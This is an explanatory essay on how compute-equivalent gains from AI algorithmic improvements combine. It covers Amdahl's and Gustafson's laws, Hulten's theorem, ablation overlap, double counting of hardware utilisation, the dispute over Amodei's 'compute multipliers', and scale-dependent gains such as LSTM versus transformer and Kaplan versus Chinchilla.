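In *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026), GPT-5.6 wrote kernels for 56 standard problems and beat the fastest existing version on 22 of them, with a median speedup of 1.235. The researchers then timed real models and found that such kernels could replace only 9 to 17% of the work in transformers, because most of the time went on operations that specialists had already optimised, mainly matrix multiplication and FlashAttention. In a recommender system, which predicts what users will click on, the share was as much as 58%. Even if these kernels ran instantly, the transformers would be at most 1.2 times as fast as before,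 and the recommender at most 2.4 times as fast.

A more realistic estimate also allows for the kernels that fail to beat existing code. On this basis, Agarwal and colleagues estimate a gain of 8.6% for the recommender and 1.3 to 2.5% for transformers. The transformer figures look too high because they appear to use the success rate and median speedup of kernels written for recommenders. Using the results from the 56 standard problems instead would give 0.7 to 1.3%, which is closer to the "roughly 1%" in the paper's abstract.

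Agarwal and colleagues treat the existing multiplication code as optimal. That may be too pessimistic, because the AI system CUDA-L2 beat Nvidia's library by 11%. If multiplication takes 80% of a model's running time, speeding it up by 11% makes the whole model 1.09 times faster. Making a part that takes 5% of the running time a million times faster would help less.

*SonicMoE* (2025) describes a kernel that affects a large part of the work. It speeds up mixture-of-experts layers, which use only some of their parameters for each token. With the new kernel, 64 chips trained a seven-billion-parameter model at 213 billion tokens a day, while an older kernel needed 96 chips to reach 225 billion. Each chip therefore processed about 1.4 times as many tokens with the new kernel.

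### Weighting by workload

The same arithmetic applies to a company's whole computing budget, with workloads in place of the parts of a program. A technique that helps one workload saves compute in proportion to that workload's share of the total. Suppose a company uses 30% of its compute for large training runs and the rest for experiments and answering users. If a technique halves the compute needed for the large runs only, the company can do 1/(0.7 + 0.15), or about 1.18, times as much work with the same budget.

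Besides the kernel, AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to Google's machines, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. The kernel saves 1% of the compute used to train Gemini, so the scheduling rule saves more compute unless training Gemini takes over 70% of Google's total. That is unlikely, because Google also runs a search engine, YouTube and a cloud business.

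Speedups from techniques for long texts also apply to only part of a developer's compute. LazyFlash's overall speedup of 1.66 is for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) on inputs of 32,000 tokens. If a developer used 5% of its compute for such training, the technique would let it do about 2% more work with the same total compute.

Averaging the speedups gives the wrong overall gain. If a technique cuts compute use 100-fold for the work that takes up half of a compute budget and leaves the other half unchanged, the average speedup is 50.5, but the total compute needed falls only 1.98-fold. The overall gain is the old total compute divided by the new total. This method also works for several improvements at once if they affect different workloads.

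### When the shares or the job change

Amdahl's formula describes one change to a fixed job, so it does not limit what a long series of changes can achieve. Once one part becomes faster, the rest takes up a larger share of the total time, so speeding up the rest has a larger effect. Suppose a part takes half the time and an engineer makes it 100 times faster. The other half now takes 99% of the new total. Doubling the speed of that half would have made the whole job 1.33 times faster before the change, and makes it 1.98 times faster afterwards.

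Amdahl wrote that it is hard to foresee how engineers will overcome the next bottleneck, but that they had always overcome earlier ones.

*HyScale* (Deng, Huang et al., 2026) addresses a series of such bottlenecks. Many recent models reduce the computation needed for attention on long texts by selecting a limited number of earlier tokens for each new one and applying attention only to those. However, the selection step still has to score every earlier token. At 1 million tokens, selection took 47% of a training step, 6.6 times as long as attention itself. When the researchers sped up selection, communication between chips and inefficient attention code became the next bottlenecks, so they improved those as well.

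Training became 2.07 times faster overall. Removing the selection step entirely would have given a speedup of at most about 1.9, so part of the gain must have come from the later improvements.

This kind of progress lasts only while engineers can improve the remaining parts. Agarwal and colleagues timed the training of a model with about 14 billion parameters and found that updating the parameters took 18% of each step. The update took 56 milliseconds, close to the 59 expected for moving the required 88 gigabytes through memory at the speed the chip can achieve. Without a different update method or better hardware, training could be at most 5.5 times faster, even if everything else became instant.

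People may also change the job when part of it gets faster. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) reports three simulations run on a machine with 1,024 processors at Sandia National Laboratories. Work that could not be split among the processors took only 0.4 to 0.8% of the time. With those shares, Amdahl's formula gives speedups of about 110 to 200, but the paper reports 1,016 to 1,021.

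The difference arises because scientists with a faster machine rarely run the old problem in less time. They run a more detailed simulation in about the same time, and nearly all the extra work is work that the processors can share. Gustafson therefore compared the machine's time with the time a single processor would need for the larger job. If N is the number of processors and g is the share of the machine's time that goes on undivided work, then

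scaled speedup = g + (1 − g) × N

For g = 0.4% and N = 1,024, this gives a speedup of 1,020. The result is consistent with Amdahl's law, and the disagreement is about which job to measure. A single processor would spend only about 0.0004% of its time on the undivided part of the larger job, and with that share Amdahl's formula also gives 1,020.

AI developers can likewise use faster attention to train on longer texts. With FlashAttention, Dao and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on texts four times as long in 3.6 days, less than the 4.7 days Megatron-LM took with the original length. The model trained on longer texts also predicted better, with a loss about 0.04 lower.

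Gustafson's argument is right about how people use faster machines, but it can make a gain look larger than it is. Few of Sandia's scientists would have paid for 1,020 times as much computing to run the larger simulations on one processor. Algorithmic progress concerns the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, so extra use of a faster part counts only as far as it improves the result. If a part becomes 100 times faster and developers use it 100 times as much, training takes as long as before. The compute-equivalent gain then depends entirely on how much the extra use lowers the loss.

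Some speedups make a previously impractical run possible, so there may be no earlier time to compare with. Path-X is a test in which a model reads a picture one pixel at a time, about 16,000 tokens, and decides whether a path connects two points. Earlier transformers had either run out of memory or done no better than guessing. FlashAttention's memory use grows in proportion to the length of the input, while standard attention's grows with the square of the length. A transformer using FlashAttention got 61.4% of the answers right. A time budget for the short texts that older models could handle would have missed this gain. The omission is serious for anyone forecasting new abilities, but it matters less for estimating how quickly the cost of an existing ability falls.

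## How separate gains combine

A training run usually benefits from many improvements at once, and how they combine depends on what each one acts on. For example, a 100-hour run might spend 50 hours on matrix multiplication, 30 on attention and 20 on passing data between chips, with no overlap. If engineers make the multiplication 2 times faster, attention 10 times faster and the data transfer 100 times faster, the run takes 25 + 3 + 0.2 = 28.2 hours, which is an overall speedup of about 3.5 times.

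This is Amdahl's law with several improved parts instead of one. If f₁, f₂ and f₃ are the shares and s₁, s₂ and s₃ the local speedups, then

overall speedup = 1 / (f₁/s₁ + f₂/s₂ + f₃/s₃)

The overall speedup can't be found by multiplying the three local speedups. Their product is 2,000, which would cut the run to three minutes, but the matrix multiplication alone still takes 25 hours.

### When gains multiply and when they overlap

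Improvements multiply when each acts on the whole process and they don't affect one another. If a new method halves the FLOPs needed for a given loss, and better code raises utilisation from 40% to 50%, the run becomes 2 × 1.25 = 2.5 times faster. The speedup is smaller if the new method relies on operations that the chips run inefficiently, because utilisation then falls.

Gains also multiply if engineers measure each one against the version just before it. If a run goes from 100 hours to 60 and then to 40, the two speedups are 100/60 and 60/40, and their product is the total speedup of 2.5. The 60 cancels out, so this holds whether or not the two changes interact.

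Multiplying speedups that were measured separately overstates the combined gain when the improvements remove some of the same waste. Suppose two filters for training text each save 30 hours of a 100-hour run, mostly by deleting the same duplicated pages, and 25 of those hours overlap. Each filter alone makes the run 1.43 times faster, and multiplying the two speedups gives 2.04. Together the filters save only 35 hours, a speedup of 1.54.

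### The geometric mean and Hulten's theorem

Economists face a similar problem when they add up productivity gains in different industries. Charles Hulten showed in 1978 that, for small changes in an efficient economy, the percentage gain in total productivity is the sum of each industry's percentage gain multiplied by its share (its sales divided by GDP). These shares can add up to more than 100% because firms sell to one another as well as to consumers, whereas the shares of time in a training run add up to exactly 100%.

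For small changes, Hulten's rule and the time budget agree. Local speedups of 2%, 5% and 10% in the three parts of the example give an overall speedup of 4.4% by the time budget and 4.5% by Hulten's rule. For large changes, the natural extension is to weight the logarithms of the speedups by their shares, which gives a share-weighted geometric mean:

2^0.5 × 10^0.3 × 100^0.2 ≈ 7.1

This is twice the speedup that the time budget gives. Baqaee and Farhi (2017) explain the difference in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*. Hulten's theorem is a first-order approximation, exact for large changes only if the shares stay constant. In the training run, matrix multiplication's share of the time rises from 50% before the changes to 89% afterwards.

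For the shares to stay fixed, people would have to use more of whatever became cheaper, in exact proportion to the fall in its cost. The run would still spend half its time on multiplication and do twice as much of it, while doing 10 times as much attention and passing 100 times as much data. All that extra attention and data would also have to make up for the smaller increase in multiplication. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, written θ. For a simple economy with one freely movable resource and the same θ everywhere, Baqaee and Farhi derive a formula that covers both rules:

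overall gain = (f₁ × s₁^(θ−1) + f₂ × s₂^(θ−1) + f₃ × s₃^(θ−1))^(1/(θ−1))

| θ | How work responds to cheaper parts | Overall gain in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Proportions stay fixed | 3.5× |
| 0.5 | Some work shifts | 4.6× |
| 1 (as a limit) | Each part keeps its share of spending | 7.1× |
| 2 | Spending moves towards the cheapest part | 24× |

At θ = 0 the formula is the time budget, and at θ = 1 it is the geometric mean.

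Baqaee and Farhi also give a correction to Hulten's rule that works for more complicated economies. In this simple case, it lowers the logarithm of the overall gain by ½(1 − θ) times the share-weighted variance of the logarithms of the speedups. When parts can't replace one another, uneven progress therefore produces a smaller overall gain than even progress. Making all three parts 7.1 times faster would make the run 7.1 times faster, but speedups of 2, 10 and 100, which have the same share-weighted geometric mean, make it only 3.5 times faster. The correction is itself an approximation and is less accurate for changes this large, giving 2.3 instead of 3.5.

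The effect is large in real economies too. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that allowing for it nearly triples the impact of the 1970s oil shocks, from 0.23% to 0.61% of world output. They also calculate that it reduced US productivity growth between 1948 and 2014 by 20 percentage points, as industries with slow productivity growth became a larger share of the economy.

For a fixed training program, θ is close to zero, because moving data faster doesn't reduce the number of multiplications the program needs. But if processing text takes less compute, for instance, a developer who can redesign the run can train a smaller model on more text. The geometric mean therefore suits choices between partial substitutes better than it suits the steps of one program, and anyone who uses it should say what is assumed to replace what.

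### Adding improvements and removing them

A researcher who wants to know what each improvement contributed can add it alone to the original system or remove it alone from the finished one. In the three-part example, these tests give different answers:

| Part | Speedup from adding it alone | Slowdown from removing it alone |
|---|---|---|
| 50% share, 2× faster | 1.33× | 1.89× |
| 30% share, 10× faster | 1.37× | 1.96× |
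| 20% share, 100× faster | 1.25× | 1.70× |
| Product | 2.28× | 6.29× |

The true total speedup is about 3.5, so multiplying the first column gives too little and multiplying the second gives too much. The gains in the example don't overlap, so these errors arise only because each part takes a larger share of the total time once the others are fast. Ablations usually work by removal, so they tend to overstate the total speedup.

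Gundlach and colleagues tested how far this happens in language models. They started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters and changed one component at a time, trying several learning rates (how much each training step adjusts the model) for each version. They then compared the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that every version reached. A model with that loss is poor by current standards, with about as much uncertainty over the next token as a choice among 200 equally likely tokens.

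The researchers also trained a "Retro" transformer with four components reverted at once. The product of the separately measured gains implied that the modern design would be 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro one, but when they compared the two directly, it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They also compared the modern design with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. The predicted gain was 21.7 times, and the measured gain was 7.9 times.

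These two confirmations largely overlap, because nearly all of the overall shortfall comes from the four reverted components. The predicted gain for the step from the LSTM to the Retro transformer was about 6.1 (21.7 divided by 3.55), close to the actual gain of 5.9 (7.9 divided by 1.33).

The size of the discount is also uncertain. The 1.33 and the 7.9 come from curves fitted to models of many sizes, but a footnote gives 2.7 and 5.9 for individual training runs. The single-component gains also appear to come from individual runs, so 2.7 is arguably the fairer number to compare with the predicted 3.55. Multiplication overstates the joint gain by a factor of 1.3 if that gain is 2.7, and by a factor of 2.7 if it is 1.33, the paper's main figure. The experiment doesn't establish how large the discount should be for other components or for larger models.

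Gundlach and colleagues explain the shortfall with an analogy. A Model T engine might run far worse in a modern car than it did in the Model T, because nothing around it fits, so testing it there would exaggerate how much engines have improved. Components of a neural network can depend on each other in the same way. Adam, a method for adjusting a model's parameters, makes transformers more efficient to train, but most of the best LSTMs used other methods.

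Training a model with all the improvements at once avoids the problem. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that layer normalisation, rotary position encoding and FlashAttention, tested together on a scaled-down GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters, gave a compute-equivalent gain of about 3.5. FlashAttention saves time rather than FLOPs, so the 3.5 can't be purely a FLOP figure, and it isn't comparable with the 1.33 or the 2.7.

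### Dividing the credit

Faster matrix multiplication sped up the run 1.33 times if engineers made that change first and 1.89 times if they made it last. The finished program is the same either way, so we can't tell from the program alone how much of the three-part speedup came from that change.

Logarithms give a consistent way to divide credit when gains multiply, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. If one change makes a run 2 times faster and an independent one makes it 5 times faster, together they make it 10 times faster, and the 2x change gets log 2 / log 10, or about 30%, of the credit. Credit based on hours saved would depend on the order of the changes. On a 100-hour run, the 2x change saves 50 hours if it is made first and 10 if it is made second.

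When gains overlap, the separate logarithms add up to more than the logarithm of the measured total. Gundlach and colleagues deal with this by shrinking them all in the same proportion. For the four reverted components, the factor is log 1.33 / log 3.55, or about 0.225:

| Component | Gain measured alone | Share of credit | Gain after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation (keeps numbers inside the network in a stable range) | 2.04× | 56% | 1.17× |
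| Rotary encoding (marks each token's position) | 1.44× | 29% | 1.09× |
| SwiGLU (a function applied within each layer) | 1.17× | 12% | 1.04× |
| Learning-rate schedule | 1.03× | 3% | 1.01× |
| All four | 3.55× | 100% | 1.33× |

The normalisation figure is the product of two gains that the researchers measured separately, 1.87 and 1.09. The schedule figure is what remains of the total gain of 3.55 after dividing out the other gains.

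Shrinking every gain equally is a convention that guarantees the parts add up to the measured whole, but nobody has shown that the overlap falls evenly on the four components. Normalisation might account for all of the overlap. Finding out would require testing every combination, which means 16 versions for four components and more than 1,000 for ten.

### Counting hardware twice

The compute that a run actually gets is

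delivered compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Forecasters often multiply the number of chips by their peak speed and an estimate of algorithmic progress. Utilisation falls between hardware and algorithmic progress, and forecasters can easily count gains from it twice.

*Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) measures utilisation against the chip's peak speed at the numerical precision in use. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 post by the researcher Steven Byrnes, collected figures for well-known training runs. The last row below comes from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

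| Run | Year | Hardware | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | 2019 | One Nvidia V100 | 30% |
| PaLM | 2022 | About 6,000 Google TPU v4 chips | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | 16,000 Nvidia H100s | 38–43% |
| MegaScale | 2024 | 12,000 GPUs | 55% |
| Llama 4 | 2025 | 32,000 Nvidia H100s | 39% |
| Beam | 2026 | Nvidia B300s | 21% (18% including warm-up after restarts) |

Utilisation shows no upward trend, but keeping it near 40% while going from one chip to 32,000 took a great deal of work because the task became harder. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts communication overhead at roughly 10–15% on 64 chips. Splitting a model's layers into four successive groups adds another 15–25% of idle time because some chips have to wait for others. Placing a job badly on a 512-chip cluster can make it two to three times slower.

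A chip can also be fast at low utilisation. Beam's chips peak at 2,250 trillion operations a second, so at 21% utilisation they perform about 470 trillion. An H100 peaks at about 990 trillion and performs roughly 400 trillion at 40%.

Byrnes gives two examples of how double counting might happen. In one, a company trains at 60% utilisation, then buys more chips, and utilisation falls to 40% because the larger cluster spends more time on communication. The company's engineers bring utilisation back to 60%, which makes the run 1.5 times faster, and they might well report a gain of 1.5. If the company went from 10,000 chips to 20,000, delivered compute rose from the equivalent of 6,000 fully used chips to 12,000, a factor of 2. A forecaster who multiplies the doubling in chips by the engineers' 1.5 gets 3 instead.

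The total gain can be counted in two ways. The first counts the doubling in chips and leaves out the repair. The second compares what the hardware delivered before the repair, 8,000 against 6,000, and multiplies that ratio by 1.5 for the repair, which also gives 2. It is a mistake to combine the hardware figure from the first method with the software figure from the second.

The other example concerns numerical precision. Training is faster when chips handle numbers with fewer bits, but the results can suffer. Byrnes imagines a company buying chips that support a lower precision, and its staff adapting the training method until the price of training falls by a factor of 1.3. The staff could call this algorithmic progress, while someone tracking hardware would count the same 1.3 as a rise in peak speed per dollar.

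*Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (Hu, 2026) shows how hard it is to divide such a gain between hardware and software. Hu trained models with 8 billion parameters on chips that support four-bit arithmetic. With 16-bit numbers, each chip processed 18,800 tokens a second. Nvidia's four-bit software raised this to 27,600, and Hu's fastest custom code reached 37,900, about twice the original speed. Only the software changed, but the gain required a chip with fast four-bit arithmetic. One of Hu's custom versions reaches 86% utilisation measured against the chip's 16-bit peak. The figure would be lower against the higher four-bit peak, so it isn't comparable with the 39% for Llama 4.

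That version also ended with a training loss 2.11% higher than the 16-bit run, and a compute-equivalent gain has to compare runs that reach the same result. With the Chinchilla constants, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 160 billion tokens should reach a loss of about 2.16. The 16-bit run would have reached the four-bit run's higher loss after about 96 billion tokens. Holding the loss fixed therefore reduces a doubling in speed to a gain of about 1.2 times. This is only a rough estimate, because the constants come from a different dataset and Hu found that training loss and later test results ranked the methods differently.

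### The dispute over compute multipliers

How gains combine is central to a disagreement about one of the best-known estimates of AI progress. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote that every leading AI company regularly discovers "compute multipliers", many of about 1.2, some of about 2 and occasionally one of about 10. These are in effect compute-equivalent gains, measured in dollars. Amodei noted that his team's work in 2020 had found improvement of about 1.68 times a year. He thought the rate had probably risen a lot since and guessed that it was now about 4 times a year.

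Two medium multipliers, or seven to eight small ones, are enough to make 4. A large company could plausibly find that many in a year. Whether they combine to give 4 depends on how the company measured them. If its researchers test each new idea against their latest recipe, at the same scale and for the same result, the gains multiply in full. If they test ideas separately and overlap is as strong as in Gundlach and colleagues' main result, a nominal 4 shrinks to about 1.4. With the milder figure of 2.7, it shrinks to 3.0. Amodei doesn't say which kind of test he has in mind.

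Byrnes objects that a fourfold gain each year for seven years would compound to about 16,000-fold, and that transformers haven't changed nearly enough to explain that. He estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018, beyond the transformer itself and one later correction to how developers sized their models, have together given less than a 10-fold gain, or about 30% a year. He suspects that much of the rest of Amodei's figure comes from work like that in the two examples, which keeps utilisation up or exploits new chips. The gains from such work are limited, because utilisation can't exceed 100% and a number can't be stored in less than one bit.

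Several readers disagreed. One pointed out that Amodei had estimated the current rate and had never said it held for seven years. Byrnes accepted the correction but still thought the quotation implied at least a 3,000-fold gain over the period, since three multipliers of 10 would already make 1,000. The inference is weak because Amodei doesn't say how many 10-fold multipliers there were. The same reader also suggested that growing research teams, and perhaps help from AI, could have sped up progress. Byrnes thought it more likely that the easy discoveries came early.

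MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argues that progress could well be much faster than in 2020, at least for matching results that some model has already achieved. It predicts that the compute needed to do so will fall about 20-fold in a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. That range includes Amodei's figure but gives it little support, and catching up is easier than advancing the frontier.

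A commenter also objected that the ablations behind Byrnes's estimate covered only six innovations, while recent models use dozens. The commenter credited Muon, a newer method for adjusting parameters, with a factor of about 2 on its own. One of the paper's authors replied that the study deliberately stopped in 2023, before many of these methods appeared. The objection still weakens Byrnes's total, which multiplies roughly 3 for models that use only some of their parameters at a time, 1.5 for the older components and 2 for everything untested. If Muon alone accounts for a factor of 2, the estimate leaves no room for gains from the other untested innovations. But the three factors were not tested together, so if their gains overlap, the true total could be lower than Byrnes's estimate.

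Readers also disagreed about data. One had assumed that compute multipliers included better training text, since developers select it with algorithms. The commenter who listed the untested innovations noted that Gopher, a 2021 model from DeepMind, matched two 2023 model families on a common-sense test with about a tenth of the compute. Byrnes replied that Gopher trained on about 20 times as much text from books, which might explain the whole difference.

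Amodei's guess of a 4-fold gain a year seems to include both efficiency and hardware, so the risk of double counting lies more in how others use the number than in his essay. He counts ways of running models more efficiently on hardware, and adds that new generations of hardware "also have the same effect". Just before giving his guess, he says that the 2020 figure left out efficiency and hardware. If hardware improves 1.5-fold a year, about 2.7-fold remains for everything else. A forecaster who takes 4 as the rate for algorithms alone and multiplies it by 1.5 for hardware would count the hardware gains twice.

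Much of the dispute therefore comes from comparing different quantities. Byrnes's 30% a year covers the core algorithm and leaves out data, methods for handling long texts, and faster code. Amodei's figure of 4 covers more, and he bases it partly on the prices charged for using models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, cost about a tenth as much as the original GPT-4, which came out 15 months earlier. Prices also reflect profit margins and the cost of running a model, so they are indirect evidence about training. Both numbers could be roughly right for what they measure, but no published joint test supports either one.

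### How to add up the gains

1. Choose one old method as the baseline and one new method to compare with it. Measure every gain at a stated point on the path between them.
2. Choose one measure of cost, such as FLOPs, hours or dollars, and one result that both methods must reach.
3. For improvements to separate parts, record each part's share of the original cost and add up what remains after the changes. Multiply only gains that act on the whole process independently, or that follow one another in sequence.
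4. Run the complete old and new methods, and take the ratio of their costs as the total. Use separate ablations only to divide the credit.
5. Count hardware once. If the hardware figure already includes more chips or a higher peak speed, leave out software work that only restored utilisation or made the new precision usable.

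## Gains that grow with the size of the training run

The calculations so far use a single number for a compute-equivalent gain, whether the run costs $250 or $500 million. This works for a scale-independent gain, where the old and new methods' curves of loss against compute have the same slope. If the new method's curve is steeper, the distance between the curves widens as runs get larger. The gain is then scale-dependent, and measuring it on a small run understates it for a large one.

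The scaling law shows how wrong. Suppose both methods approach the same irreducible loss E, but with different constants:

old method: L = E + P × C^(−p)

new method: L = E + Q × C^(−q)

If the new method uses compute C and its gain is g, the old method needs gC to reach the same loss. Therefore

P × (gC)^(−p) = Q × C^(−q)

and solving for g gives

g = (P/Q)^(1/p) × C^(q/p − 1)

When p and q are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is the same at every size. Otherwise the gain is itself a power of compute. Gundlach and colleagues measured exponents of 0.067 and 0.093 for two kinds of neural network, which makes the power 0.093/0.067 − 1, or about 0.39. Ten times the compute then makes the gain 2.4 times as large, and a million times the compute makes it about 200 times as large. (If C stands for the old method's compute, the power is 0.28, but the gain at any given loss is the same.)

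### From the LSTM to the transformer

The exponent is 0.067 for the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which compresses all earlier text into a fixed-size set of numbers, and 0.093 for the transformer, which can access any earlier token directly.

Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds on web text, at sizes from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. They tuned the learning rate separately for each kind and then fitted a curve to the best runs above 10¹⁶ FLOPs. They did the same for the "Retro" transformer, the version with four components reverted:

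| Network | Exponent | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 |
| Retro transformer | 0.089 | 74.9 |
| LSTM | 0.067 | 39.7 |

The modern transformer's gain over the LSTM grows from 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 to 29-fold at a loss of 4.4. The 29-fold figure seems to involve some extrapolation, because the largest LSTM run used about 10¹⁷ FLOPs by the 6ND rule, and the fitted curve gives a loss of about 4.8 at that compute.

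The two transformers have nearly the same slope, so Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain from the four components as constant. They also found no clear difference in slope between two methods of adjusting a model's parameters. The small difference between the transformers' slopes does matter over large increases in compute, though. With exponents of 0.089 and 0.093, a millionfold increase would almost double the modern transformer's gain over the Retro one.

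It is less clear why the transformer's curve is steeper than the LSTM's. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) points out that a transformer can process all the tokens of a text at once during training, while a recurrent network such as an LSTM has to process them in order. This lets a transformer make better use of many chips, but it saves time rather than FLOPs, so it can't by itself explain a steeper curve plotted against FLOPs.

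### Dividing compute between model size and data

The other large scale-dependent gain in the study came from changing how developers split a compute budget between a bigger model and more text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule that put most of any extra compute into the model. With ten times the compute, the rule called for about 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as many tokens. Two years later, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. Later work traced Kaplan's error to testing small models, leaving some parameters out of the count, and using a fixed warm-up period at the start of training.

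Gundlach and colleagues did not train models to measure this gain. They assumed that the Chinchilla scaling law is correct and calculated the loss that a developer would get by following each rule. Their formulas give these results:

| Training compute (FLOPs) | Kaplan's rule | Chinchilla's rule | Gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 1.7 million parameters, 960 million tokens | 10 million parameters, 170 million tokens | 2.6× |
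| 10¹⁹ | 270 million parameters, 6.2 billion tokens | 230 million parameters, 7.3 billion tokens | 1.0× |
| 10²² | 41 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 5.2 billion parameters, 320 billion tokens | 3.4× |
| 10²⁴ | 1.2 trillion parameters, 140 billion tokens | 41 billion parameters, 4 trillion tokens | 18× |

As training runs get larger, the gain first shrinks and then grows. Around 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the rules lead to almost the same model, so a test at that size would have shown little or no gain.

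These figures assume a developer who followed Kaplan's rule exactly, which real developers didn't always do. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, while Kaplan's formula would have given it about 510 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. By the same calculation, the formula's split would have needed 11 times as much compute as the best split, and GPT-3's actual split about 3 times as much.

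### The total for 2023

To estimate total progress, Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to the size of leading training runs in 2023, roughly 10²² FLOPs. Small rounding errors in the exponents become large errors over such a distance, so the totals here are the paper's own:

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
| LSTM to a transformer that follows Kaplan's rule | 352× |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× |
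| Everything else | about 2.6× |
| Total | 3,360× |

On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total. Most of the last factor is an assumed doubling from mixture-of-experts models. The researchers also calculated the curve for the Kaplan-style transformer, by taking the measured curve of the Retro transformer and worsening it by the amount that Kaplan's rule would. An error in the 3.7 figure would therefore change the split between the first two rows but not the total.

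The same change of architecture that gives about an 8-fold gain in a tiny run gives a gain of hundreds-fold or more at the frontier, with no further invention. This explains much of the gap between the gain of less than 100-fold that known components accounted for in small runs and the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues inferred from finished models.

This total comes from a revision of November 2026. The original version, from a year earlier, gave 6,930 for the same period, as does the abstract that Gundlach and colleagues submitted to a 2026 conference. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, uses the original version's figure of 21,400 for 2025.

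### The same models, two rates of progress

When gains depend on scale, the rate of progress depends on the reference algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who invents nothing new and trains one mixture-of-experts transformer after another with the same recipe, using 4.2 times as much compute each year. The recipe's gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, so after five years it is 11.5 times as large as at the start. Its gain over dense transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, stays at a factor of 2, so the rate of progress is 0%.

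Both figures are valid because they predict the same losses. With LSTMs as the reference, effective compute grows by a factor of 4.2 × 1.63, or about 6.8, each year, but the LSTM's curve is flatter, so each increase in compute reduces loss by less. With dense transformers as the reference, effective compute grows by a factor of only 4.2 each year, but the curve is steeper. Either way, the loss above E falls by about 12% a year.

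A forecaster who applies the growth of 6.8 from the LSTM comparison to a transformer's scaling curve will wrongly predict a fall of 16% a year. This error is easy to make because published rates of algorithmic progress seldom include the reference algorithm's scaling curve. A steady historical rate is also poor evidence of a steady supply of new ideas, since growing budgets can produce the same trend from one old idea.

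For planning a future run, the sensible reference is the method the developer would otherwise use, which in 2026 is not an LSTM. An LSTM is a reasonable reference for a historian who wants to know how much methods have improved since 2012, as long as the historian states the amount of compute at which they are compared.

### How far the curves can stretch

By the 6ND rule, the largest transformer in the experiments used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, so the estimate for 2023 extends the transformer's curve by a factor of about 50,000. If an LSTM needs over 1,000 times as much compute as a transformer trained with 10²² FLOPs, it needs more than 10²⁵ FLOPs, so its curve has to extend to over 100 million times the compute of the largest LSTM run in the study. Nobody knows whether an LSTM trained with that much compute would stay on the curve. If its loss stopped falling before reaching the transformer's,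 no amount of compute would be enough to match the transformer, and the gain would have no finite value.

Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the total depends on the difference between the exponents, which is 0.026. When they kept the LSTM's loss at 10¹⁶ FLOPs as measured and made the difference 25% smaller or larger, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The LSTM exponent varied only between about 0.0605 and 0.0735, but small changes in it have a large effect when extrapolated over several orders of magnitude. When they changed the exponent without holding the measured loss fixed, the total ranged from 17 to 2.16 million, but those curves no longer fit the experiments, so the first range is more useful.

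The 25% is a scenario, not a margin of error. The statistical uncertainty in the LSTM's exponent is only about 0.001, enough to change the total by 30 or 40%. The larger doubts are whether the researchers trained the LSTMs well enough and whether results from small models carry over to large ones. Across the scenarios they tried, the two scale-dependent changes still supplied most of the total. The evidence that most of the measured gain depends on scale is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular total.

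The totals changed much less when the researchers varied the assumed irreducible loss from 1.6 to 2.2. However, exponents from different papers are hard to compare because papers treat irreducible loss differently. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys published scaling laws and finds that nearly all of those fitted without an irreducible loss have exponents of about 0.05. Comparing an LSTM exponent from one paper with a transformer exponent from another could show a large scale-dependent gain that comes entirely from the difference in fitting methods.

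A more serious worry is that the LSTMs were undertuned. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. The standard LSTM recipe used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to stop it memorising a small dataset. In the study, turning dropout off lowered a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. On the fitted LSTM curve, the same improvement would take roughly eight times the compute, which is about as large as the transformer's whole advantage at a loss of 5.3.

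A better setting would not necessarily change the slope, however. If it helps LSTMs of every size equally, the curve moves sideways and the total falls by a constant factor. Only a setting that helps large LSTMs more than small ones would undermine the finding of scale dependence. Gundlach and colleagues checked one alternative, an LSTM with two layers instead of one. It was worse at every size and had a flatter curve. They also cite Droppo and Elibol, who found a steeper curve for transformers than for LSTMs in a 2021 study of speech models.

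Sanderson and colleagues provide some evidence from larger runs. They estimate that the transformer brought a 20- to 50-fold gain, using compute figures from the 2017 paper that introduced it. The basic transformer took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs to train for translation, while a comparable rival took 7.7 × 10¹⁹, about 23 times as many. The curves of Gundlach and colleagues imply a gain of about 90-fold for the Retro transformer with that much compute. The comparison is loose because some of the 2017 rivals were not LSTMs, but it suggests that the transformer's advantage over the best alternative of its day was smaller than its advantage over a plain LSTM.

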